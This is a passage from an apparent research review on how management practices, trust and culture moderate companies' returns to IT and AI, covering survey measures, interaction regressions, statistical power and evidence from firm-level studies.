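Small scoring decisions can matter a lot. ONS first published a mean of 0.60 for 2020 and has since revised it to 0.49. Part of the revision comes from new weights, which make the sample more representative. ONS had also reverse-coded the answers about bonuses and, when a company had no indicators or targets, had treated the follow-up questions as missing instead of scoring them zero. If the invented company stopped using indicators, its score should fall from 0.62 to 0.53, but under the old treatment it would have fallen only to 0.60. The revision of 0.11 is almost twice the improvement ONS now reports between 2020 and 2023. Coyle and colleagues still leave two items out of their version of the 2020 score while they examine the data further.

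ONS does not specify who in the company should fill in the questionnaire, and a finance director and a personnel manager may know different things. In May 2026, ONS presented an analysis of how answers vary with the respondent's occupation. Participation is voluntary, and only 26.9% of the 53,433 companies in the 2023 sample replied. In the 2020 wave, companies that had also answered in 2017 were probably better managed than average.

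In the survey's first wave, ONS found that a management score 0.1 higher was associated with 9.6% higher productivity. But the score measures how structured a company's management is, which can differ from how good it is. A company that reports no underperforming managers gets 0 on the question about them, the same as one that ignores poor performance. Hourly reviews of indicators earn twice as many points as monthly ones, and bonuses for individual results earn more than bonuses for the company's results.

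None of the 16 questions covers whether people can experiment, admit failure or trust their managers. A design studio with few targets and a shared bonus would score badly even if its culture were inventive. Scur and colleagues acknowledge that the World Management Survey also leaves out innovation, and that strict targets might harm a company that designs highly innovative products. Management scores are therefore a poor measure of innovation-oriented culture, and the two might even change the returns to AI in opposite directions.

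### Trust and change-management capacity

Scales of trust in management usually separate trust from the reasons for it. In *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, Mayer and Davis (1999) had employees rate top managers' ability, goodwill and integrity, and separately rate their own willingness to let those managers affect things that mattered to them. These separate ratings are useful with AI because employees may consider their managers competent enough to introduce a tool but doubt that those managers will share the benefits.

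Economists sometimes measure trust less directly. In *The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (2012), World Management Survey researchers used the level of trust in the region where each of almost 4,000 companies had its headquarters. Companies from high-trust regions delegated more decisions. This measure doesn't depend on what managers want to claim about their company, but it captures how much people in a region trust others in general, not how much workers trust their own employer.

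To measure trust in tools, many researchers use or adapt a scale from Jian, Bisantz and Drury's *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (2000). Its 12 statements cover whether a system is, for example, reliable or deceptive. If 80 of an AI tool's 100 drafts are correct, a worker who accepts all 100 may report more trust than one who accepts only the correct ones, but will get worse results. Researchers who want to know whether trust raises the return to AI therefore also need to record which outputs people accept.

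Measures of change-management capacity overlap heavily with the other traits. Judge and Douglas (2009), in *Organizational change capacity*, developed a scale of 32 statements in eight dimensions, including trustworthy leadership, trusting followers and an innovative culture. A company with high trust will score well partly because the scale measures trust.

### Measuring culture from text

Li, Mai, Shen and Yan (2021), in *Measuring Corporate Culture Using Machine Learning*, used transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with financial analysts, instead of questionnaires. They began with a few words that clearly expressed each of five values (innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork). A model trained on the transcripts then found other words that speakers used in similar contexts. A company's score for innovation depends on how often its executives use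 words from the innovation list when they answer analysts' questions.

Researchers can score what executives say on calls with investors for thousands of companies over many years, and the executives do not know that their answers will be scored. But the score measures only what executives talk about to investors. An executive whose company has just bought an AI system will probably talk more about innovation, so the score may rise even though nothing has changed for the staff. The method also leaves out companies that do not hold these calls, including most small ones.

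Employees' online reviews show how people inside a company see its culture. *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* (Sull, Turconi and Sull, 2020) compared companies' official values with what employees wrote about them, and found no correlation between how much a company emphasised a value and how well employees thought it lived up to that value. This agrees with the research Chicago Booth summarised, in which proclaimed values appeared irrelevant to performance. Reviews have their own bias, since people with strong feelings are probably more likely to write them.

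*Dissecting Corporate Culture Using Generative AI*, a later paper by Li, Mai and other colleagues, uses generative AI to extract descriptions of culture from analysts' reports. AI can take account of context that a word count misses, such as whether an analyst is praising a company's teamwork or complaining about its absence. But it cannot remove the bias of analysts, who know how profitable a company is and may credit a successful one with a good culture for that reason.

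## Testing for moderation, and why it is hard to detect

Researchers who have scores for readiness, trust or management can test whether companies with high scores gain more from a technology. They usually do this with a regression that includes an interaction term. This method needs far more companies than most studies have, and it can show an interaction where none exists.

### The regression and its coefficients

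The four-cell example was a regression without noise. For real companies the equation is

Y = b₀ + b₁A + b₂R + b₃(A × R) + e

Y is performance, A again marks adopters, R is now a readiness score instead of a yes or no, and e is everything else that affects performance. The coefficient b₀ is the average performance of non-adopters with a readiness score of zero, and b₁ is the gain from adopting at a company with that score. As before, b₂ is the direct effect of readiness and b₃ is its moderating effect, but both are now measured per point of the score.

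People often misread b₁, which is the gain from adoption when R, the readiness score, is zero. Suppose that scores run from 1 to 5, and that companies gain 2 from adopting if they score 2 and 8 if they score 4. Then b₃ is 3 and b₁ is −4, which makes adoption seem harmful even though no company can score zero. If the researcher subtracts 3 from every score, b₁ becomes 5, the gain for a company that originally scored 3, while b₃ is still 3. The gain at any score is b₁ + b₃R, and reporting it at several scores, with margins of error, is more useful than reporting b₁ alone.

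### The demand test and the production test

Economists test for complementarity in two ways. They check whether better-organised companies buy more of the technology (the demand test), and whether organisation and technology interact in an equation for output, as in the regression above (the production test). Bloom and colleagues used both for IT and point out that the two tests rest on different assumptions. If companies differ in organisation but have no other reason to differ in IT, organisation completely determines how much IT each one buys. The demand test then works well, but the production test fails because companies with the same organisation never have different amounts of IT.

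For example, suppose a company with readiness R gains R × x − x²/2 from spending x on AI. It gains most by spending x = R, so companies with readiness 2 spend 2 and gain 2, and companies with readiness 4 spend 4 and gain 8. A company with readiness 2 would gain nothing by spending 4, but none does, so researchers cannot tell from the data whether the gain of 8 comes from readiness, spending or the combination. The production test works only if some companies choose badly, adjust slowly or face unexpected price changes.

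Masschelein and Moers (2020) used simulations in *Testing for Complementarities between Accounting Practices* to measure how much this matters. Each simulated company tried between 2 and 64 random combinations of two practices and kept the most profitable. In samples of 300 companies with a real complementarity, the best version of the production test detected it almost every time when companies had tried only two combinations, but in only about 5% of samples when they had tried 64. The demand test detected it in at least 84% of samples, however many combinations companies had tried.

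When there was no complementarity, the demand test gave a false positive in about 5% of samples, the rate researchers normally accept. The best production test did so in about 15%, and the version most common in accounting research did so in 16% to 48%. With yes-or-no practices, these extra false positives disappeared, but the production test then detected a real complementarity in at most 54% of samples.

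These results favour the demand test, though perhaps less for AI than for accounting practices. In the worst case that Masschelein and Moers simulated, the demand test gave false positives in 37% of samples, because most companies would do best to adopt both practices fully, whether or not the practices were complements. AI may be approaching that situation, since 69% of companies in the four-country survey already use it. Many companies are also still working out how to use AI, and the production test does better when companies' choices are far from the best ones.

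### How unobserved traits fake or hide complementarity

Companies know things about their own costs and returns that researchers cannot see. Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, analysed how this biases tests of complementarity between practices. The direction of the bias depends on whether the practices are complements and on how their unobserved returns correlate.

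Suppose that readiness has no effect on the return to AI, but well-kept data raises that return from 2 to 8. If 80% of ready companies and 20% of unready ones have well-kept data, the average return is 6.8 in ready companies and 3.2 in unready ones. Researchers using the production test would find an interaction of 3.6 and attribute it to readiness, although it comes entirely from the difference in data. The demand test would mislead them in the same way, because companies with well-kept data buy more AI and also tend to be ready.

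Unobserved traits can also hide a real complementarity. Suppose AI is worth 8 to the half of companies whose work suits it and nothing to the rest. Readiness adds 4 to the gain in either case, and adopting costs 3. Every ready company adopts, and their gains of 12 and 4 average 8. Unready companies adopt only if their work suits AI, and they also gain 8. A researcher who compared adopters before and after adoption would find the same average gain in ready and unready companies, although readiness adds 4 to every company's gain. The demand test would give the right answer, because all the ready companies adopt and only half of the unready ones do. It would fail if companies were short of money and had to choose between training staff and buying software, because the two would then look like substitutes.

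If the researcher can measure data quality, the production equation needs to include both data quality and its product with adoption, because data quality changes the gain from adopting and a control alone would not capture this. In the accounting literature they examined, Masschelein and Moers found only two studies that included such terms.

Unmeasured traits are harder to deal with. Athey and Stern warn that several methods can be wrong in the same direction, so agreement between the demand and production tests is weaker evidence than it seems. They propose estimating the demand and production equations together, using outside influences that affect which practices companies adopt but are unrelated to the unobserved returns. Klein (2007), in *Athey on Organizational Complementarities*, calls these influences "activity-specific instruments".

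*Estimating Management Practice Complementarity Between Decentralization and Performance Pay*, by Hong, Kueng and Yang, uses one such influence, the differences between Canadian regions in how steeply income tax rises with earnings. Steeper taxes make bonuses less attractive but probably have little to do with how well a company delegates decisions. For AI, a grant awarded by lottery could serve the same purpose. It is much harder to think of an outside event that changes only a company's culture.

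Lokshin, Carree and Belderbos (2007), in *Testing for complementarity and substitutability in the case of multiple practices*, warn that testing more than two practices pair by pair can give biased results, and they develop a joint test instead.

### Interactions between questionnaire scales

Many studies of culture and AI use structural equation models. These treat a trait such as readiness as unobserved and measured imperfectly by several questionnaire answers. The model estimates how closely each answer follows the trait, then estimates the relationships between traits, which reduces the effect of errors in the answers.

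An interaction is harder to measure, because no survey question measures "readiness times AI use". One solution is to multiply readiness answers by AI answers in pairs, which gives up to 15 products for five readiness items and three AI items, and to treat the products as indicators of an unobserved interaction. A simpler one is to give each company a score on each trait and multiply the two scores. *How Are We Testing Interactions in Latent Variable Models?*, a review of practice in organisational research, found that researchers very commonly use the full method for direct effects but abandon it for interactions, and so lose the correction for measurement error where they most need it.

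Multiplying two scores also multiplies their errors. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences. If researchers measure both scores from their averages and the scores are roughly normally distributed, the reliability of the product is

(reliability of X × reliability of Z + r²) / (1 + r²)

where r is the correlation between the scores. Two uncorrelated scales with a respectable reliability of 0.8 give a product with a reliability of only 0.64, so a test needs about 1.6 times as many companies as it would with perfect measures. A correlation of 0.5 raises the reliability of the product to 0.71.

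A study that records adoption as yes or no, without error, loses less statistical power, because the product of adoption and readiness is then as reliable as the readiness score. But the readiness score may be unreliable. In the aid organisations that Shea and colleagues surveyed, one respondent's answers had a reliability of at most 0.09 as a measure of the organisation. At that reliability, a test would need about 11 times as many companies as it would with a perfectly reliable score.

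### How many companies a test needs

In *Effect Size and Power in Assessing Moderating Effects of Categorical Variables* (2005), Aguinis, Beaty and colleagues reviewed 30 years of moderation tests in three leading journals of management and applied psychology. They measured the size of an interaction by f², the variation it explains divided by the variation the regression leaves unexplained. They could calculate f² for 261 tests, and the median was 0.002.

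The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. To have an 80% chance at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly 7.85 / f² companies. The table also shows the power of a study with 250 companies, the median sample in the accounting surveys that Masschelein and Moers examined.

| f² | Position in the review | Companies needed for 80% power | Power with 250 companies |
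|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | Median | about 3,900 | 11% |
| 0.0053 | Larger than three-quarters of the effects | about 1,500 | 21% |
| 0.009 | Mean | about 870 | 32% |
| 0.02 | A "small" effect by the usual convention | about 390 | 60% |

Culture might matter more than gender or ethnicity, which were the moderators in 108 of the 261 tests, but the median effect for all the other moderators was also 0.002. Aguinis and colleagues suspect that the true effects are larger, because unreliable measures and other design flaws shrink the estimates, and that researchers have wrongly dismissed many real moderators. However, correcting for unreliable measures of the predictor and outcome raised the median only to 0.003.

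An f² of 0.002 can still matter a great deal to a company. In the four-cell example, ready companies gained 8 from adopting AI and unready ones gained 2. Suppose that half of all companies are ready, that half of each group has adopted AI, and that other factors give output per worker a standard deviation of 33.5. The interaction then has an f² of 0.002, and a researcher needs 3,900 companies to be reasonably sure of detecting it, even though readiness quadruples the gain from AI.

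With 250 companies, the standard error of that interaction is about 8.5. A positive estimate is significant only if it is above about 16.6, so any significant positive estimate will be nearly three times the true value of 6 or more. A nonsignificant result is hardly more informative, because its margin of error would be about 17 either way.

Uneven groups make the problem worse. If only one company in ten were highly ready, the same example would need about 10,900 companies. Simulations in *Methodological Artifacts in Moderated Multiple Regression and Their Effects on Statistical Power* (Aguinis and Stone-Romero, 1997) found that group sizes, a narrow range of scores, or a correlation between the two predictors could greatly affect power. Surveys of AI users often have a narrow range of readiness scores, because companies with very low readiness may never have adopted AI.

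### Units, percentages and ratings

An interaction measured in units can disappear when measured in percentages, as in the four-cell example. If AI raises output per worker from 100 to 110 at unready companies and from 200 to 220 at ready ones, the interaction would appear in a regression of output but not in one of log output, and both results would be correct. The difference in units matters to a group deciding which of its subsidiaries should get a tool first, but a percentage is usually the fairer measure for the claim that ready companies use AI more effectively. If AI raised output at ready companies and lowered it at unready ones, the interaction would remain on any scale.

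Rating scales can also make AI appear to help unready companies more, simply because the scales have an upper limit. If managers rate their company's performance from 1 to 7, a ready company that starts at 6 can rise by only one point, while an unready one that starts at 3 can rise by four. Domingue and colleagues (2022) found that conventional regressions can give biased interaction estimates and many false positives when the properties of the outcome measure do not match the model's assumptions.

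### When one person answers every question

In many surveys, one manager rates the company's readiness, its use of AI and its performance. A cheerful manager may give high marks for all three. This is common-method bias, and it can make direct relationships look stronger than they are.

Siemsen, Roth and Oliveira showed in *Common method bias in regression models with linear, quadratic, and interaction effects* (2010) that common method bias cannot create interactions, though it can severely shrink them. If respondents' cheerfulness adds about the same amount to every rating, the ratings rise together, but the link between AI and performance gets no steeper among companies with high readiness scores. Many researchers have taken this as reassurance that an interaction found in survey data must be real.

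*Interaction Effects May Indeed Be Artifacts of Common Method Variance* (2026) argues that this reassurance is mistaken. Bias also need not be the same for every answer. A manager who believes that AI improves results only in well-prepared companies, and who considers their own company well prepared, may rate its results generously for that reason. The manager's belief would then produce an interaction in the data. Siemsen and colleagues' result probably holds for a general tendency to answer cheerfully, but it cannot rule out bias of this kind.

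Studies usually report statistical checks for common-method bias. *Dynamic Capabilities for AI-Enabled Exploration* (2026), which took all its data from a single source, is typical. Its researchers promised anonymity, put the questions in random order and ran three checks. In one, a single factor explained 28.4% of the variation in the answers, well below the usual limit of 50%. But a bias that accounts for far less than half of the variation could still create or hide a small interaction. Performance figures from company accounts would be better evidence than any of these checks.

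### Other sources of false interactions

Adopters may differ from non-adopters before the technology arrives. *AI Revolution, Meet the Credibility Revolution*, a software vendor's blog post, reports that engineers who took up generative AI at one customer had performed differently from their colleagues before they adopted it. Such selection distorts the estimated interaction between adoption and readiness if it works differently in ready and unready companies. Perhaps only the best engineers try the tool in an unready company, while everybody does in a ready one.

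Measuring readiness after adoption can also mislead. If a tool works well at some companies and badly at others, staff at the successful ones will probably report more trust and readiness afterwards. A survey taken then would show that ready companies gained more, even if readiness had no effect. Adoption can also lower a company's score, as at the older factories that dropped structured management practices after adopting AI.

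A curved effect can also look like an interaction. Suppose that the gain from AI is the square of the weekly hours of use, whatever a company's readiness. Unready companies use it for one or two hours and gain 1 or 4, while ready ones use it for three or four hours and gain 9 or 16. An extra hour adds 3 in the unready companies and 7 in the ready ones, but only because the ready ones already use AI more. An unready company that went from three hours to four would also gain an extra 7.

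*On the Ambiguity of Interaction and Nonlinear Main Effects* (2015) shows that when two predictors are related, data alone cannot always distinguish a curved effect from an interaction. Adding squared terms often helps, and *Should Moderated Regressions Include or Exclude Quadratic Terms?* (2024) recommends presenting results with and without them. Kalnins (2026), in *Honey, Who Shrunk the Standard Errors in my Moderated Multiple Regression?*, found false interactions even when the predictors were unrelated. They appeared in 10% to 17% of simulated regressions that left out small curved effects, instead of the expected 5%. One form of robust standard error removed the excess.

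Researchers also tend to test several moderators at once. A study with four types of culture and five measures of performance has 20 possible interactions. If none is real and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025 would correct for this, but would leave even less power to find a real effect.

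Finally, some researchers split the sample and compare the results by eye, but a claim about moderation needs a test of the difference between the groups. Suppose that ready companies gain 8 from a tool and unready ones gain 2, each with a standard error of 3. Only the gain of 8 is significant, but this does not show that the tool works only in ready companies. The difference between the gains is 6, with a standard error of about 4.2, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 16% of the time if the true gains were equal.

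### What a convincing test would need

A convincing study would specify one moderator and one main outcome in advance. It would measure the moderator before anyone adopts the technology, using a questionnaire answered by several people in each company. It would measure performance from accounts or production records and report the gains in both units and percentages. It would also record how much people used the technology, to separate the return to adopting it from the return to using it, and follow companies for several years in case reorganisation lowers output at first.

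The number of organisations matters more than the number of workers. A survey of 5,000 people at ten companies has a sample of only ten for comparing company cultures. Measuring the same companies before and after adoption can reduce the number needed, because it removes each company's permanent advantages from the comparison. If output per worker has a standard deviation of 33.5 but changes in it have a standard deviation of 10, testing the four-cell interaction takes about 350 companies instead of 3,900.

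Something other than the company's own judgement, ideally a lottery, should also decide who gets the technology. A researcher could then compare its effect in ready and unready companies without worrying that only the most promising unready ones had adopted it. The comparison would show whether ready companies gain more, but the cause might be their data or skilled staff rather than their readiness.

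To show that readiness itself causes the larger gain, a researcher has to vary readiness as well as access to the tool. One design would randomly give a quarter of companies the tool, a quarter help with managing change, a quarter both and a quarter neither. The interaction would measure how much the help adds to the gain from the tool. Trust and culture take years to build, so researchers can't assign them at random. For them, the best realistic evidence combines a score measured before adoption, a technology that arrived for reasons outside the company, and an interaction that remains when the researcher also lets the gain vary with skills, data and size.

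## Company data on earlier information technology

Most of the evidence that organisation changes the returns to technology comes from studies of computers and data analysis, not AI. Four of these studies did much to establish the idea. None meets every condition for a convincing test, but all four measured results by recorded output, such as sales or crimes solved, not by managers' own opinions of them.

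### Computers, teams and skills

Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied large American companies in a series of papers, the best known from 2002. They surveyed personnel managers at about 400 companies in 1995 and 1996, and combined the answers with data on the companies' computers and accounts from 1987 to 1994. Bloom and colleagues describe the 2002 paper's measure of organisation as six questions: three about teamwork, two about who decides the pace and method of work, and one about employee involvement. A high score meant that work was decentralised.

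In one analysis, the three economists divided companies at the median for IT capital and again at the median for decentralisation. The table shows each group's output relative to companies below the median on both, after allowing for labour, other capital, industry and year.

| | Less IT | More IT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less decentralised | 0 | +0.2% | 0.2 points |
| More decentralised | +0.4% | +6.6% | 6.3 points |

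The interaction is about 6 percentage points. Its standard error, inferred from those of the individual figures, is roughly 2.7 points, so the true value could plausibly be between about 1 and 11 points.

The pattern for skills was stronger. Companies with more IT produced about 3% less than those with less IT where production work needed little skill, but about 7% more where it needed more skill, a difference of about 10 percentage points.

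Both results concern moderation. The same data also show joint adoption. In about 60% of the annual records, the company was high on both IT and decentralisation or low on both, compared with the half one would expect if the two were unrelated.

One objection is that successful companies may simply have the money for computers, skilled staff and new ways of working. This would explain why companies with all three did best, but not why those with only IT or only skills did worse than those with neither. However, those shortfalls are weak evidence against the objection, because both were about 3% with standard errors of around 2 points, and there was no shortfall for decentralisation.

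A bigger problem is that the survey recorded how companies organised work only at the end of the period, and the companies that were decentralised by then had also been adding IT faster. Some may have decentralised because of their computers, or because their computers had already brought them gains.

Some companies lacked the right combination, however profitable it was, partly because it is hard to assemble and hard to see from outside. In 1997, Brynjolfsson, Renshaw and Van Alstyne described a manufacturer that made several mistakes and reversals before its computer-intensive production system worked. The company then painted its factory windows black to stop competitors copying the system.

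### American owners and British workplaces

Output per hour in the United States grew by 1.3% a year from 1980 to 1995 and by 2.2% a year from 1995 to 2006. In Europe, growth slowed from 2.3% to 1.4%, although European companies could buy the same computers at similar prices. Bloom and colleagues studied American-owned workplaces in Britain to find out whether the American advantage came from being in America or from how American companies manage.

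The data covered more than 11,000 British establishments (individual workplaces, such as shops or factories) between 1995 and 2003. American multinationals owned about 8% of them and other foreign multinationals 31%. The table shows how much higher the output elasticity of IT was under each type of foreign owner than under a British one, with standard errors in brackets.

| Sample | American owner | Other multinational owner |
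|---|---|---|
| All establishments | 0.020 (0.007) | 0.004 (0.005) |
| IT-intensive sectors, using changes within each establishment | 0.037 (0.014) | 0.000 (0.006) |
| Before a takeover | −0.067 (0.075) | −0.043 (0.046) |
| One to three years after a takeover | 0.054 (0.027) | 0.007 (0.015) |
| One year after | 0.019 (0.038) | −0.009 (0.020) |
| Two or three years after | 0.066 (0.029) | 0.012 (0.016) |

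In IT-intensive sectors such as retail, wholesale and business services, 10% more IT capital was associated with about 0.5% more output at American-owned establishments and about 0.1% more at other establishments. In the remaining sectors, American-owned establishments had no clear advantage.

Bloom and colleagues tested several other explanations for American companies' advantage from IT. If these companies had shifted profits to Britain on paper, or could charge higher prices, their returns to materials and other capital should also have looked unusually high, but they did not. Multinationals from outside Europe and America had no such advantage, so being strong enough to expand across an ocean does not alone explain it.

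American-owned establishments also had more IT per worker than those of other multinationals. The demand test therefore agrees with the production results.

### What the takeovers add

American companies might have done better because they had chosen sites where computers were especially useful. Takeovers help to check this, because the owner changes while the building, the local workforce and British regulation stay largely the same. Bloom and colleagues examined establishments in IT-intensive sectors that were taken over, and compared American buyers with British and other foreign ones.

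Before the takeovers, the establishments that Americans would later buy got no more from IT than the others. They began to get more from it only in the second year after the takeover. This delay fits the idea that new owners need time to reorganise, and it is hard to explain if American companies had simply bought establishments that already used IT well.

The takeover evidence is weaker than its reputation. It includes only 261 observations from before takeovers, compared with 1,006 from after them. The 95% confidence interval for the American coefficient before takeovers runs from about −0.21 to 0.08, which includes the estimate of 0.054 after takeovers. The data therefore cannot rule out that American buyers chose establishments that already had an equally large advantage. The change in the American coefficient and the difference between American and other multinational buyers after takeovers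 both have p-values of 0.097, so neither is significant at the usual 5% level.

A takeover also changes many things at once. An American buyer may bring new managers, better software, different products or access to a larger supply network, as well as its own rules for promotion and pay. The British data did not include measures of management, so the takeover results show at most that ownership affects the return to IT, not which part of ownership is responsible.

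### People management in seven countries

Bloom and colleagues matched World Management Survey interviews from 2006 with accounts and computer records for 720 companies in Britain and six other European countries. They focused on four "people management" questions, which covered hiring, rewards, promotion and what happens to poor performers. They measured IT as computers per employee.

Without the management scores, the interaction between American ownership and IT had a coefficient of 0.179 (standard error 0.073). Adding the interaction between people management and IT reduced the American coefficient to 0.078, and it was no longer significant. The new interaction had a coefficient of 0.140 (standard error 0.034), which is an estimate of σ, the term in the production function that makes the return to IT depend on organisation.

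For a European company with average people management and no foreign owner, 10% more computers per employee was associated with about 1.4% more sales per employee. The figure was about 2.8% for an otherwise similar company whose people management score was one standard deviation above average, and only about 0.1% for one whose score was one standard deviation below.

This is the clearest evidence of moderation in the four studies. People management had little direct effect at an average level of IT (coefficient 0.027, standard error 0.022), so its value seems to have come largely from being combined with computers. Companies with higher people management scores also had more computers per employee, so the two were adopted jointly.

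Bloom and colleagues conclude that people management accounts for most of the American advantage from IT. The estimated advantage fell by 56%, to 0.078, when they accounted for people management. But the standard error is 0.072, so the true remainder could be zero or as large as the original advantage. The management interviews took place at the end of the 1999–2006 period, so successful use of IT may already have improved the practices they recorded.

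In a stricter version that used only changes within each company over time, the interaction was 0.128, almost as large as before, but its standard error more than doubled to 0.077. Adding an interaction between IT and the share of staff with degrees reduced the people-management interaction to 0.099, which was significant only at the 10% level. Skills may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of people management.

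Interactions with the other parts of the management score (shop-floor operations, targets and monitoring) were positive but not significant, and the interaction with the overall score was not significant either. The difference between these results and the one for people management may be due to chance, but it is a reason to be cautious about overall scores such as the one ONS publishes, which may mask the effect of the practices that matter most for a given technology.

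By their rough calculation, the higher American return to IT could explain about half of the difference in productivity growth between America and Europe after 1995. To get that figure, they assumed that the advantage they found in Britain applied throughout the IT-intensive half of the American economy.

### Police departments

Garicano and Heaton (2007), in *Information Technology, Organization, and Productivity in the Public Sector*, studied the same question in American police departments from 1987 to 2003, using a national survey and FBI crime figures. They counted how many of nine tasks, such as dispatching officers or recording warrants, each department had computerised. Their main outcome was the clearance rate, the number of crimes for which police made an arrest divided by the number reported.

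Computers alone made almost no difference to the clearance rate. Computerising all nine tasks instead of none changed it by −0.04 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.6. Departments that computerised also gave new officers about 200 more hours of training and were somewhat more likely to require college experience, so they adopted IT and skills together, but with no visible gain in performance.

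Part of the problem was that computers changed the crime statistics. Departments that computerised their records reported about 10% more crimes, but no clear increase in murders or vehicle thefts, which people nearly always report. Better recording of minor crimes lowers the clearance rate even if officers solve as many cases as before. Garicano and Heaton allowed for this and still found no benefit from IT in general.

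Garicano and Heaton then looked at Compstat, which the New York Police Department introduced in 1994. It combined up-to-date crime maps with regular meetings at which commanders had to explain what they were doing about crime in their areas. They counted a department as using a similar system if it had elements of five practices: computerised crime analysis, skilled officers, organised problem-solving, using feedback from citizens, and assigning officers to particular areas.

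About 11% of the 1,768 departments in this part of the study had the full set in at least half of the survey years. Their clearance rates were 2.0 to 2.3 percentage points higher; the average was about 22%. None of the five practices clearly raised the overall clearance rate on its own. In the published version, Garicano and Heaton (2010) conclude that IT improved productivity only when combined with particular practices.

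The result is weaker evidence of moderation than that conclusion implies. The regression included each practice and an indicator for having all five, but no separate interaction between IT and the other practices. The other four may therefore work well together with or without IT. Few departments could have provided evidence of this, because about 86% already used IT to analyse crime.

The study also compared departments with each other rather than tracking each one over time, because the survey first covered most of the practices in 1997 and the answers were erratic. The police in Little Rock, for instance, reported using one problem-solving method in 1997, 1999 and 2003, but not in 2000. The departments that adopted the whole system may have been better led, in which case they would have solved more crimes anyway. Garicano and Heaton call the results "only suggestive".

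### Predictive analytics in American factories

Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran (2021), in *The Power of Prediction*, studied predictive analytics, a technology closer to AI that uses data to forecast things such as demand or production. Its methods range from simple statistics to machine learning. With the US Census Bureau, they asked more than 30,000 factories how often they had relied on it in 2010 and in 2015. The share using it rose from 73% to 80% among factories with data for both years, but most users relied on it only yearly or monthly.

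Factories that used predictive analytics had 2.9% higher sales than similar factories with the same inputs. The difference fell to about 1.5% when the researchers also accounted for IT capital, workers' education, the design of the production process and management practices. At an average factory, 1.5% is worth about $464,000 a year.

Two checks suggest that analytics caused some of this gain. Factories that adopted it between 2010 and 2015 did not outperform non-adopters until 2014, so their better performance did not precede adoption. The researchers also estimated the effect using adoption prompted by government rules that require some factories to collect data, for example on emissions. This estimate was almost six times as large as the one from the ordinary regression. They attribute the difference to errors in measuring use, and perhaps to unusually large gains at the factories that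 the rules pushed into using data. Regulated factories may also differ in other ways that affect their sales.

The gains were limited almost entirely to factories that had at least one of three complements:

- a large stock of IT capital
- a high share of workers with degrees
- a production process designed for a steady, efficient flow of goods

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these three factors as interactions, so they count as moderators. The evidence is most persuasive for the production process. Fewer than 0.7% of factories a year switched to continuous-flow production, so analytics is unlikely to have led factories to adopt this design. Steady production also generates plenty of comparable data and makes the future more like the past, which helps forecasting. But these factories also tend to have more machinery and automation, and the rules on data collection don't help separate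 the effects of these traits from the effect of the design.

### From practices to culture

The four studies measured team structures, rules for promotion and dismissal, police procedures, education, equipment and factory design. None included questions to employees about what they valued or what their colleagues would think of a failed experiment, although people often cite this research as evidence that culture determines the returns to technology.

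The results may partly reflect culture. American multinationals' European subsidiaries scored higher on people management than those of most other countries' multinationals, even though they operated under the same labour laws. They seem to have brought a way of working with them, and shared beliefs about merit may be part of it. However, Bloom and colleagues suggest other reasons why American companies manage people differently: stronger competition at home, more graduates, lighter labour regulation and fewer family firms that pass to the eldest son.

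Management practices also explain the takeover results better than culture does. A new owner can change the rules for pay and promotion within two years, but shared assumptions usually take longer to change unless the owner replaces many of the staff.

The practices also reflect different kinds of culture. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt scored companies higher for using self-managing teams and promoting people who worked well in them. Bloom and colleagues scored them higher for rewarding strong performers and removing weak ones. A company could easily score well on one measure and badly on the other. Bloom and colleagues expected high scores to reflect employees' freedom to experiment, but none of their four questions covered it, and staff who fear dismissal may experiment less.

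Factories designed for flexible production, including those that develop prototypes, gained less from predictive analytics than those designed for efficiency. This fits poorly with the simple idea that more innovative cultures gain more from technology. The flexible factories may not have had more innovative cultures, but one would expect to find such cultures there. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also distinguish analytics from an "evidence-based" culture. They controlled for management practices and the use of data in decisions, but did not study whether these complement analytics.

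Culture could still matter by making the right practices easier to introduce, or by affecting whether staff follow them in earnest. Researchers could test this as Bloom and colleagues did for American ownership, by estimating the interaction between culture and IT, then adding the interaction between IT and management practices. If the culture coefficient then disappeared, culture would probably be working through those practices or merely accompanying them, whereas a coefficient that remained would suggest that culture contributes something beyond them.

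## Company data on AI

Researchers have less company data on AI than on earlier IT, and most of it shows which companies adopt AI or what happens on average afterwards. The most detailed figures come from American manufacturing, where AI's first effect seems to have been a loss.

### Early losses in American factories

McElheran and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau on two sets of data. One covers about 28,500 factories that answered a compulsory survey for 2021. The other covers about 55,000 manufacturing companies in 2012 and 2017, and tracks their growth to 2021. The AI studied was industrial, for example machine vision that inspects products or software that predicts equipment failures. About 23% of factories used some AI in 2021, and on average it covered only 8% of production.

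The researchers combined answers about AI into an index on which one unit is one standard deviation. Before any adjustment, factories one unit higher on the index had about 10% more value added (roughly, sales minus the cost of materials and services), but they were also larger. Once the researchers allowed for size, industry and a few other traits, the gap shrank to 0.6%, and the true gap could easily be zero. After they also allowed for management practices, education, age and capital equipment, factories one unit higher on the index had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital together.

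Most of the final drop came from accounting for capital equipment. Factories with more AI tend to have more machinery, so leaving machinery out of the analysis makes some of the output it produces look like an effect of AI.

Some of the 1.33% loss may have come before the factories adopted AI. Factories with lower labour productivity in 2019 used somewhat more AI in 2021, although this result is significant only at the 10% level.

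### Why one estimate is 1.33% and another 44%

Factories choose how much AI to use, and those that expect to gain most will probably use most. To get around this, McElheran and colleagues used an instrumental variable, an influence that changes how much AI a factory uses but affects its productivity in no other way. Theirs came from a question about barriers to AI. About 12% of managers cited a lack of AI expertise at the factory. Where managers did not cite it, the AI index was 0.083 higher and labour productivity was 0.064 log points (about 6%) lower. If AI is the only reason for that gap in productivity, the effect of a full unit of AI is

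−0.064 / 0.083 = about −0.77 log points

The same method gives −0.587 log points for total factor productivity, a fall of 44%.

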